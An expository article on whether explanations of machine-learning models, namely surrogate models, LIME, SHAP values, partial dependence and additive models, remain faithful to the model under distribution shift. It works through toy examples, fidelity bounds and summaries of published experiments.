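# Do Explanations of Model Behavior Remain Valid Outside the Training Distribution?

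## What does it mean for an explanation to hold outside the training distribution?

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a patient's test results or the beginning of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a risk score or the next word. Models often have so many parameters that nobody can tell from them how the model produces a given output. Researchers therefore build explanations, which are simpler descriptions that can be used to predict the model's output. An explanation may be a short formula, a list of rules, a ranking of the inputs by influence, or a diagram of the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behavior.

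Researchers usually fit and check an explanation on inputs much like the model's training data, but the people who use it often care about other inputs. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) point out in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* that many of the faults an explanation is supposed to expose only appear when the data change. For instance, a hospital model may have learned that patients with asthma seldom die of pneumonia, a pattern that need not hold among another hospital's patients. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes estimating performance on unfamiliar inputs as critical for safe deployment, and detecting such failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

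### Faithful to the model, or true of the world

Write f for the model and g for the explanation, both functions of the same input x. Choose a loss ℓ that is zero when the two outputs agree and positive when they differ: the squared difference, say, or simply 1 for any disagreement between two labels. Choose also a distribution P over inputs. The infidelity of g under P is the expected loss,

L_P(g, f) = E_{x∼P}[ℓ(g(x), f(x))],

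and g is faithful on P when this number is small. (Much of the literature uses the word "fidelity".) Lakkaraju and colleagues define the usual way of constructing an explanation with the same quantity: out of some family of simple models, take the one with the lowest expected loss against f. For yes-or-no classifiers, *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes the share of a given set of examples on which g and f agree from the probability that they agree under a distribution. Either way, a faithfulness score means little until someone states the inputs behind it. In most published work those inputs come from the support of the training distribution, the region of input space where that distribution puts probability.

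Some models need no separate g. A person can work through a short set of if-then rules by hand and get the same output as the computer, so g equals f and the infidelity is zero under every distribution. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts this full fidelity with proxies fitted to a finished model, which usually work differently from the model they approximate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation fitted afterwards cannot match the model everywhere, because then the model would have been interpretable all along. The explanation is therefore liable to be wrong in some parts of the input space, and even where its outputs nearly match the model's, it may rely on quite different inputs. For example, ProPublica used a linear model to approximate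 COMPAS, a commercial score of defendants' risk of reoffending, and Rudin objects that this gave no grounds for concluding that COMPAS relied on the same factors.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that every model simplifies something. On this view, accepting an explanation with some fidelity to a model is much like accepting an interpretable model with some fidelity to the world, provided that users know where the simplification departs from its target. This seems right as a defense of approximations, but it helps less once the inputs shift, because users then don't know where g departs from f. The interpretable models Rudin favors have a limit too. A doctor can use a readable rule to see what the model will output for a very unusual patient, but that output may still be absurd.

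That last possibility concerns how well f matches the world, which infidelity doesn't measure because its formula contains no correct answers. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) uses "accuracy" for how well a model predicts unseen instances and "fidelity" for how well it imitates the black box. Which of them matters depends on who needs the explanation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan with a biologist who wants to know which genes govern a leukemia's response to drugs. The applicant needs to understand the bank's model, quirks included, while the biologist cares about the model only as a way to learn the biology. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of dividing credit for an output among the inputs, one that credits only inputs the model uses and one that also credits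 inputs correlated with them. Resetting applicants' top-ranked features to the average lowered the predicted risk of default far more when the ranking credited only inputs the model uses. The method that also credits correlated inputs was better at recovering the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that the experimenters had chosen to determine a simulated drug response.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs closely but match the real outcomes less well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a neural network to medical insurance costs and then a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in those outputs but only 67% of the variance in actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variance in costs, and an ordinary linear regression on the costs accounted for 78%. The 67% figure is somewhat suspect. With plenty of data, the best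 line through an accurate network's outputs should nearly match the best line through the costs themselves, so the surrogate should not fall so far below the ordinary regression.

Eshbaugh's housing experiment is more telling. It used Californian homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution for training, and the top and bottom tenths for testing. The surrogate's faithfulness, again as a share of variance, was about 0.65 both in the middle and at the top. Yet in the middle it predicted real prices worse than the network did, by 0.199 in root-mean-square error, and at the top it predicted them better, by 0.086. The network had gone wrong on the richest homes, and the faithfulness score gave no hint of it. (In the bottom tenth the score fell to 0.289. Eshbaugh attributes this to nonlinear behavior there, though a share-of-variance score can also fall simply because the outputs vary less.)

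*From Observation to Insight* (2026) recounts a starker case from physics, in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted trajectories accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics, so even a flawless explanation of one of them would not describe gravity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat a mechanism found inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which then need their own evidence from experiments or new data. Whether an explanation still holds when the inputs shift is a narrower question, because it concerns only f and g.

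### Three ways for inputs to change

A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs used for fitting and the inputs used later. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) classifies shifts by their relation to the support of the training distribution, which matters a good deal for what researchers can prove.

In the mildest case, the same kinds of input appear in different proportions. For example, a clinic may see a higher proportion of elderly patients than the training data contained, though the training data did include some.

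In a joint shift, each input stays within its familiar range, but the inputs appear in new combinations. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) gives a minimal example in which the training data cluster around (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and the new data cluster around (a, a). The number of unseen combinations grows very fast as factors are added. With 20 on/off factors, the baseline and the 20 single-factor settings cover only 21 of over a million combinations. This situation is common in drug discovery, where laboratories test drugs one at a time but want to know about mixtures, and in genomics, where they silence one gene at a time. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) study this design in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*. A joint shift is easy to miss because checking each input separately reveals nothing unusual.

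An out-of-range input has at least one value outside the range seen in training, such as an age of 105 when the oldest patient in the training data was 90.

When a model has many inputs, it is hard to be sure that a new case resembles the training data. Šola and colleagues cite work arguing that in high dimensions most test points lie outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point. A point outside the hull can still be within the support of the training distribution, because the hull depends on which points were sampled. Still, being told that a case is "similar to the training data" is less reassuring for a model with 500 inputs than for a model with two.

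### Perfect agreement, then a gap of ten

Two inputs are enough to show the difficulty. Let the model be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 5·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1)

and the explanation g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂. Suppose that in training both inputs run from 0 to 10 but never differ by more than 1, as two measurements of nearly the same thing might. Then x₁ − x₂ − 1 is never positive, the last term of f vanishes, and f and g agree exactly. More data from the same source would never reveal a disagreement.

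The input (3, 0) combines two values that each appear in the training data, but never together. For this input, the explanation gives 3, while the model gives 3 + 5·(3 − 0 − 1) = 13.

If we replace the 5 with any number c, the model still agrees with g on all the training data, but its output at (3, 0) becomes 3 + 2c. That output is −7 when c = −5 and 3 when c = 0, in which case g is right everywhere. Agreement on the support alone therefore can't show whether g is wrong outside it, by how much, or in which direction. The kind of shift doesn't determine this either, since g is still exactly right at (12, 12), where both inputs are out of range.

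Lakkaraju and colleagues give a version with yes-or-no outputs. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are perfectly correlated. The model outputs yes when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation predicts yes when x₁ is at least zero. The explanation is perfectly faithful while the correlation holds, but it uses the wrong input. If the two inputs instead vary independently, each positive as often as negative, the explanation matches the model half the time, which is no better than chance.

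*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. It compares them to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the two-input example, a query at (3, 0) tells the hypotheses apart. Such a query is easy to run because f is a program that accepts any input, whereas nobody can observe the outcome for a patient who doesn't exist. Choosing which inputs to query is harder, because a space of several hundred dimensions can't be mapped the way a plane can, fairly thoroughly, and the shift that makes an explanation fail is often one that nobody foresaw.

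Deliberately testing an explanation outside the training data is still far better than not testing it there at all. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* of an "illusion of understanding" when researchers validate an explanation only on the distribution that produced it. They call for tests under controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could be mistaken for it. Here, that would mean testing on inputs where x₁ and x₂ no longer vary together.

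### What a check on the old inputs guarantees

While new inputs stay inside the support, the old check does carry over in part, and a short argument gives the amount. Let P be the training distribution and P′ the new one. The density ratio κ is the smallest number for which P′(A) ≤ κ·P(A) holds for every set A of inputs. If the distributions have densities p and p′, this amounts to p′(x) ≤ κ·p(x) at essentially every x. Since the loss is never negative,

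L_{P′}(g, f) = ∫ ℓ(g(x), f(x)) p′(x) dx ≤ κ ∫ ℓ(g(x), f(x)) p(x) dx = κ·L_P(g, f).

An explanation's infidelity after a distribution shift is at most its infidelity before the shift multiplied by the density ratio. Netanyahu and colleagues prove this for general measures and call it a folklore guarantee.

Their version of the bound compares a predictor with the true function. The same proof works if the explanation replaces the predictor and the model replaces the true function. Applying the bound to the world requires assuming that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed while the inputs shift. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption explicitly, but a new treatment can suddenly make it false. Applying the bound to a model with frozen weights avoids this problem, because the model is the same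 function before and after the treatment is introduced.

Suppose g disagrees with f on 1% of training inputs, and the shift makes no kind of input more than 20 times as common. After the shift, they disagree on at most 20 × 1% = 20% of inputs. The shift can reach this limit if the inputs that become 20 times as common are exactly those on which g and f disagree. At a ratio of 100, the limit is 100%, which any g would satisfy. Ratios this large arise easily when inputs have many features. If ten independent features each shift so that some of their values become twice as common, some combinations of those values become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common. Simchowitz and colleagues say the standard bound may be too pessimistic, and they prove tighter bounds for functions that are sums of separate terms. Those bounds use the additive form as extra information.

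The bound gives no guarantee when P′ extends beyond the support of P. If P′ puts any probability on a region A where P puts none, the condition becomes P′(A) ≤ κ·0, which no finite κ satisfies. In the two-input example, the infidelity before the shift is 0. Suppose one input in a thousand is now (3, 0) and the rest are distributed as before. The squared gap at (3, 0) is 100, so the infidelity rises to 0.1, which is larger than any finite multiple of 0.

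If the loss never exceeds M, the infidelity can still be bounded when some new inputs fall outside the support. With a share q of them outside, it is at most κ·L_P(g, f) + M·q, where κ is computed only on inputs inside the support. If the loss is the rate of disagreement, M is 1, so having 5% of inputs outside the support would raise the 0.2 above to 0.25. But the added term counts every outside input as a failure, so it doesn't depend on how good the explanation is.

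### What could fill the gap

Outside the support, something other than agreement on old data has to connect g to f. Netanyahu and colleagues state the general condition that extrapolation may become possible once one can identify structure that constrains the right answer on new inputs. Their simplest example is fitting a linear function to a linear problem. Šola and colleagues prove that the full distribution of responses to single drugs can determine the responses to mixtures, if the responses follow a particular form in which noise enters before the nonlinear step and pushes the outcome steadily in one direction. Their neural-network implementation does not enforce all of these assumptions, and we can only guess whether a real drug follows this form. The prospects for extrapolation are better when explaining a model, because engineers can sometimes build the structure into the model or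 prove that the finished function has it.

Even a weak property of the model can limit how wrong an explanation is where there are no data. Suppose someone had proved that the model in the example is monotone in both inputs, meaning that raising one input while the other stays fixed never lowers the output. The points (1, 0) and (3, 2) both lie in the support, where the model's outputs are 1 and 5. Moving from (1, 0) to (3, 0) raises only x₁, and moving from there to (3, 2) raises only x₂, so the output at (3, 0) would have to lie between 1 and 5. The explanation's answer of 3 could then be wrong by at most 2. The f above is not monotone, since raising x₂ from 0 to 2 at x₁ = 3 lowers its output from 13 to 5. The question is which such properties real models have, whether by assumption, by design or by proof, and how tightly each one limits the difference between explanation and model where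 there are no data.

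## Do feature attributions and local approximations survive a shift in the data?

Many of the most widely used explanations are feature attributions, which split a model's output into contributions from its inputs. A bank might report, for instance, that an applicant's income added 12 points to a credit score and recent debts subtracted 30. When the data shift, people can reuse an explanation fitted to the old data or run the method again on each new input. In experiments, reused explanations have become considerably less faithful to the model. Rerunning the method doesn't always help, partly because these methods query the model at artificial inputs that may resemble neither the old data nor the new.

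### How the methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier. To explain how a classifier labels an email, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a linear function g of a limited number of words to the classifier's outputs, minimizing

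Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²

over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original email x grows. For a picture, LIME grays out patches instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues require g to match the model only near x, and the width σ determines what counts as near. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that the choice of width strongly influences the result. In the two-input model from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 5·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1), a narrow fit around (3, 3) gives both inputs a weight of 1. The fit matches the model exactly nearby, but its prediction is off by 10 at (3, 0). A wide fit includes some of the steep region and gives weights that are right in neither place.

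A local explanation can still help people predict that a model will do badly on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who saw this could predict that the classifier would do badly on posts without such words.

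Partial dependence describes the average output as one input varies. To compute it for input j at the value v, set input j to v in every row of the data, leave the other inputs alone, and average the model's outputs:

PD_j(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(row i with input j set to v).

Suppose the data for the two-input model are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Setting x₁ to 3 in each row gives the inputs (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3), where the model outputs 13, 9, 5 and 6. The partial dependence at x₁ = 3 is therefore 8.25, but the model outputs 6 at (3, 3), the only observed point with x₁ = 3. We should expect some difference because the average includes lower values of x₂. If the model were x₁ + x₂, the same calculation would give 4.5. The 3.75 difference between 8.25 and 4.5 comes entirely from the outputs at (3, 0) and (3, 1), which lie outside the support.

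Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of an attribution method called SHAP. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. Reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average over every possible order. With n inputs in the full set N, the value for input i is

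φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, no other additive attribution has all three properties they consider desirable. One is that a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

Most models can't run with inputs missing, so v(S) requires filling in the unknown ones. If we fill them in from all four rows, as partial dependence does, the expected output at (3, 3) is 3 with nothing known, 8.25 with x₁ known, 4.5 with x₂ known and 6 with both known. Then

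φ₁ = ½[(8.25 − 3) + (6 − 4.5)] = 3.375,
φ₂ = ½[(4.5 − 3) + (6 − 8.25)] = −0.375.

According to these numbers, x₂ lowers the output, even though x₂ is at its highest value and the output equals x₁ + x₂ in every row of the data.

### What to fill in for a missing input

The calculation above used marginal Shapley values, which fill in missing inputs without regard to the known ones. Conditional Shapley values fill them in only with values that occur alongside the known ones. In the data, x₁ = 3 occurs only with x₂ = 3, so knowing either input gives an expected output of 6, and each input receives 1.5. Chen and colleagues compared these two methods on loan and gene data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two coincide only when the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but suggested approximating them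 by assuming independence, which amounts to computing marginal ones.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this approximation is itself the right definition. In their example, a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two inputs are always equal in the data, taking the values 0 and 1 equally often. When both are 1, the conditional method gives the unused x₂ an attribution of 0.25, while the marginal method gives it zero. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. Income and age may be correlated in the population, but anyone can enter a new income without changing the age. On this view, an attribution should describe how the output changes when someone does this.

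The first argument on the opposing side is that the resulting inputs can be strange. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of census records that combine "never married" with "husband". *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that if an image classifier happened to label pictures with many blacked-out pixels "dog", this quirk could distort the explanation of an ordinary photograph of a dog.

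Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often such distortions matter. They generated data with 20 inputs that normally agree, apart from noise, and made outliers by flipping the first five. A detector found every outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five inputs received the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong with the most noise tested. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. This test is close to a worst case for the marginal method, because mixing values from different rows itself produces outliers.

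In their other experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal value for sex fell to zero in the second, while the conditional values stayed similar. An auditor who wants to know whether women are treated worse today should prefer the conditional values, because the fine-tuning changed few predictions. However, the two networks may well behave differently on a population in which sex is no longer associated with the same jobs and marital statuses, and the conditional values give little indication of that.

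The two-input model shows the same trade-off. If we replace its 5 with any number c, the marginal values at (3, 3) become 1.5 + 0.375c and 1.5 − 0.375c, while both conditional values stay at 1.5. Marginal values therefore carry some information about the model's behavior outside the support, which someone facing a joint shift needs. But they reduce this information to one number per input, and nobody could work out from 3.375 and −0.375 that the model outputs 13 at (3, 0).

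Conditional values depend on the data as well as the model. If x₁ and x₂ later vary independently over the same four values, the conditional values at (3, 3) change from 1.5 for each feature to 2.75 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, even though the model, input and output are unchanged.

### Queries where there are no data

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue more generally against artificial inputs. They mainly criticize permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises. In a dataset with columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column assigns pregnancy to men and women at about the same rate, so some rows describe pregnant men.

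In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. For random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks trained on 2,000 examples, the two correlated inputs ranked above the other three with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. For linear regressions, all the inputs ranked correctly.

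To find out why, Hooker and Mentch trained forests on an outcome that depended only on x₁, but included a correlated input, x₂. Where there were data, the forests' output varied only with x₁. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, each tree averaged training points from one end of the data or the other, so the forests' output also varied with x₂. Shuffling sends many queries into those corners. Neural networks failed differently, with outputs outside the data that varied widely from one training run to the next.

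Hooker and Mentch judge the importance scores against the function that generated the outcomes. But the scores have some validity as descriptions of the forest, because the forest does respond to x₂ in the corners, and anyone who uses it there after a joint shift will see that response. Some of their recommended remedies remove or shuffle an input and retrain the model. This avoids the empty corners, but it measures how useful the input is to a new model, so a user who has to rely on the old model may learn little about it.

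The effect of the artificial inputs varies greatly between models. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of Boston house prices. The most accurate, a linear regression with interaction terms, accounted for 92% of the variance in held-out prices, but the artificial inputs still distorted its SHAP values. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0 (the average price was about 22.5), SHAP gave the tax rate a value of 448. The model had predicted a price of about −1000 for one of the artificial inputs used to calculate that value. The effect on SHAP values was small for a neural network and a random forest, although shuffling still made access to highways look about four times as important to the network as a more realistic shuffle did.

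### How far an attribution can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how much attributions change when the input or the model changes. Suppose the model has d features and Lipschitz constant L, meaning its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Moving the input a distance r then changes the vector of marginal Shapley values by at most 2√d·L·r. For conditional Shapley values, L + 2BM replaces L, where B bounds the size of the model's output and M bounds how fast the distribution of the missing features can change as the known ones change. M can be very large when one feature is nearly a combination of the others, so conditional values may differ sharply between similar inputs.

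When the model changes, however, conditional values have the advantage. The conditional values of two models differ by at most 2√d times the models' largest disagreement on the support, whereas the bound for marginal values uses the models' largest disagreement on any input. In the two-input example, f and x₁ + x₂ agree throughout the support, so they have the same conditional values, but their marginal values differ.

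These limits are loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. With 100 inputs and L = 1, a move of 0.1 could change the attributions by as much as 2. They also found that attributions became more stable when they trained networks with a penalty on large weights. But stability under small changes doesn't show that an attribution is faithful after a large one, since an attribution that never changed would be perfectly stable whether or not it was faithful.

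### Tests on shifted data

In 2020, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether explanations fitted to a neural network's predictions in one place still matched its predictions in another. They used records of defendants on bail, high-school students and hospital patients, with each dataset covering two places. LIME and SHAP normally explain one prediction at a time, so they kept the local explanations for a few representative people and applied the nearest one to each new person. On the bail data, LIME's agreement with the network fell from 79% to 64%, and SHAP's from 76% to 66%. Across all three datasets, the two methods lost between 12% and 19% of their original agreement.

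Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed choosing the explanation with the smallest worst-case error over a set Δ of small changes to the inputs:

minimize over g: E_{x∼P}[max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(g(x + δ), f(x + δ))].

If this quantity is at most ε, with the absolute difference as the loss, then an allowed change to a single input changes g and f by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. In the two-input model, where training inputs differ by up to 1, raising x₁ by another 1 can already increase f by 5 more than it increases x₁ + x₂. A fit that allowed for such changes would account for this error, but it would give no guarantee about larger changes.

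Explanations fitted this way lost only 0–7% of their agreement. The best version, a collection of local rule sets, went from 82% to 77% on the bail data. Some of the smallest losses are less impressive because agreement was low to begin with. A single logistic regression lost nothing on the student data, but it had matched the network for only 57% of students. The largest losses, 21–23%, came from MUSE, an older method that fits rules to the training data alone. Lakkaraju and colleagues think LIME and SHAP held up better than MUSE because they query the model at altered inputs. This comparison is some evidence for using artificial inputs, though the methods differ in other ways too.

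Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested what happens when the attributions are computed afresh. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify reviews from one source and then applied it to reviews from others. Five attribution methods ranked the words in each review. One measure of faithfulness, called comprehensiveness, was the drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top-ranked words, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Chrysostomou and Aletras expected faithfulness to fall on unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases the scores rose. They also scored a random ranking of the words, and its scores often rose too. The results for a model trained on Yelp reviews include these:

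| Reviews tested | Random ranking | DeepLift | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| IMDB | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The score for DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input, rose from 0.16 to 0.23, but its lead over the random ranking was 0.04 in every row. Scores probably rose overall because predictions on unfamiliar text are more fragile, so deleting almost any words changes them more. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments, DeepLift went from slightly better than random on familiar reviews (0.29 against 0.26) to slightly worse on grocery reviews (0.25 against 0.27). Only the method that multiplies a word's attention weight by its gradient beat the random ranking throughout. One weakness of these comparisons is that a review with half its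 words deleted is itself an artificial input.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and results from 2020 and 2022 may not carry over to newer models, but recent work gives little reason for optimism. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP without any deliberate shift in the data. It compares SHAP values for 116 features from a sparse dictionary (a learned set of directions that describe a network's activations) with the effects of pushing the activations along those directions. For a linear classifier, the importance SHAP gave a feature had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of its effect, and SHAP did not predict the direction of the effect at all. The classifier's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. Under a shift, even the sign of an attribution can depend on the dictionary. In one example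 from *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), the same features scored −0.55 for favoring nationality words with the original dictionary and +1.39 with one adapted to the new data.

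## When does an additive model carry over to new combinations of familiar values?

An attribution reduces a model's behavior to one number per input, whereas an additive model keeps a whole curve for each. Its output is a sum of functions of single inputs,

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

and the functions f₁ to f_d are its shape functions. Statisticians call this a generalized additive model (GAM). Many GAMs pass the sum through a fixed function at the end, for example to turn it into a probability. If a hospital's risk score is additive, the hospital can print each shape function as a graph. A doctor can then find the score for any patient by reading one value off each graph and adding them up.

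In a strictly additive model, no input's effect can depend on another input. Raising a patient's blood pressure from 120 to 160 must add the same amount to the score at age 30 as at age 80. Some GAMs relax this by including terms for pairs of inputs, and *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) defines additivity more broadly, as the assumption that there are no interactions above a chosen order. When a model is strictly additive, its outputs for some combinations determine its outputs for others, including combinations that never occurred in training.

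### Filling in a missing cell

Suppose two inputs can each be 0 or 1, and an additive model outputs 1 at (0, 0), 3 at (1, 0) and 4 at (0, 1). Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2 when x₂ is 0, so it must also add 2 when x₂ is 1. The output at (1, 1) is therefore 4 + 2 = 6. In symbols,

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0).

Any two additive functions that agree on three of the cells also agree on the fourth. This holds whether the two functions are a model and the truth or an explanation and a model.

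Now suppose the data contain only (0, 0), with an output of 1, and (1, 1), with an output of 6. Changing both inputs adds 5, but no amount of data from these two combinations can determine how much each input contributes. If x₁ adds 2 and x₂ adds 3, the output at (1, 0) is 3. If x₁ adds 10 and x₂ subtracts 5, the output at (1, 0) is 11.

For larger tables, we can use a drawing to check whether the observed combinations determine the whole table. We write the values of x₁ in one column and the values of x₂ in another, and draw a line between two values whenever the data contain them together. The observed outputs determine the whole table if the lines connect every value to every other, directly or through intermediate values. If the drawing has separate pieces, we could add 7 to f₁ and subtract 7 from f₂ for all the values in one piece without changing any observed output. The outputs for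 combinations of a value in that piece with a value outside it would change by 7, so the data don't determine them. In a ten-by-ten table, 19 well-chosen cells out of 100 are enough to connect all 20 values.

The same reasoning settles the earlier two-input example, if we assume that the model is additive. In training, its inputs never differed by more than 1 and its output was x₁ + x₂. For an additive model,

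f(3, 0) = f(3, 2) − f(1, 2) + f(1, 0) = 5 − 3 + 1 = 3,

and all three inputs on the right lie in the support. Monotonicity only placed the output between 1 and 5.

With more than two inputs, the condition becomes one of linear algebra. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) proves a version for probability densities whose logarithms are sums of additive terms. Each combination is represented by a list of zeros and ones that records which value each input takes. A model that is right on the observed combinations is then right on every combination in their "discrete affine hull", which contains the combinations whose lists are weighted sums of the observed lists, with weights that add up to 1. In the small table, the weights for (1, 1) are 1, 1 and −1. With 20 on/off factors, the baseline and the 20 single-factor settings determine an additive function on all of the roughly one million combinations.

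Small errors in the observed outputs can add up. If each output is off by at most δ, the answer at (3, 0) can be off by as much as 3δ, because it combines three of them. The answer at (10, 0) combines eleven, so its error can reach 11δ.

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, turn this into a bound on average error. For two inputs with finitely many values, they prove that the mean squared difference between two additive functions grows after a shift by a factor of at most

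(2/λ₂) · max Q(xᵢ = t)/P(xᵢ = t),

where P is the training distribution, Q is the new one, and the maximum is over the values t of each single input. The number λ₂ is an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the table of probabilities. It is positive exactly when the drawing is connected, and close to zero when only rare combinations hold the drawing together.

For example, suppose (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common in training, and all four combinations are equally common afterwards. Then λ₂ is 1/2, the largest single-input ratio is 1.5, and the bound is 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6. Calculating the worst case directly gives a factor of 3, so the bound is loose but useful. The general reweighting bound gives no guarantee here, because (1, 1) never occurred in training.

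### What correlation costs

Suppose that two continuous inputs are jointly Gaussian in training, with correlation ρ, and that they later become independent while each keeps its own distribution. The difference between two additive functions is itself additive, so we can write it as u(x₁) + v(x₂). Assume that u and v each have mean zero. (A constant difference would add the same amount to the error before and after the shift.) The training error is

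E(u + v)² = E u² + E v² + 2 E uv.

The last term causes the trouble, because u and v may be large but nearly cancel when x₁ and x₂ move together. Fortunately, there is a limit to how well they can cancel. Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Extreme Eigenvalues of Nonlinear Correlation Matrices with Applications to Additive Models*, cite a result that Lancaster proved in 1957: no function of x₁ and function of x₂ can have a correlation larger in size than |ρ| when the inputs are jointly Gaussian. Hence

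E uv ≥ −|ρ| √(E u² · E v²) ≥ −|ρ| (E u² + E v²)/2,

where the last step uses the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Substituting this into the training error gives

E(u + v)² ≥ (1 − |ρ|)(E u² + E v²).

When the inputs are independent, E uv is zero and the error is exactly E u² + E v². The error is therefore at most 1/(1 − |ρ|) times the training error. This limit is 10 times the training error at a correlation of 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99.

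An additive model can carry over poorly to new combinations of familiar values. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂, the fitted model is 2x₁, and both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The model's error is x₁ − x₂, so its mean squared error is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. This is only 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99, but it rises to 2 when the correlation disappears.

We can use the same inequality to judge how far to trust the graphs of the shape functions, because E u² + E v² is also the combined error of the two centered shape functions. In the example, the graph for x₁ is twice as steep as it should be and the graph for x₂ is flat, though the predictions on the training data are almost perfect. Moving a constant from one shape function to another is harmless, and centering them removes this difference. The errors that correlation hides are harder to spot, and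 these same errors appear after a joint shift.

Guo and Zhang prove the inequality for any number of inputs, with 1 − |ρ| replaced by λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. λ_min is 1 when the inputs are uncorrelated and 0 when one input is an exact linear combination of others. Their result also covers inputs that are transformations of hidden Gaussian variables, such as incomes whose logarithms are Gaussian. In that case, λ_min is computed from the correlations between the hidden variables.

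Without some assumption of this kind, we cannot use the ordinary correlation between features to judge whether an additive model will carry over to new combinations. Suppose x₁ is Gaussian with mean zero and x₂ always equals x₁² in training. Their correlation is zero, yet the additive function x₁² − x₂ is also zero on all the training data. Adding any multiple of this function to a model leaves its outputs on the training data unchanged, but can change its output for a new combination by any amount.

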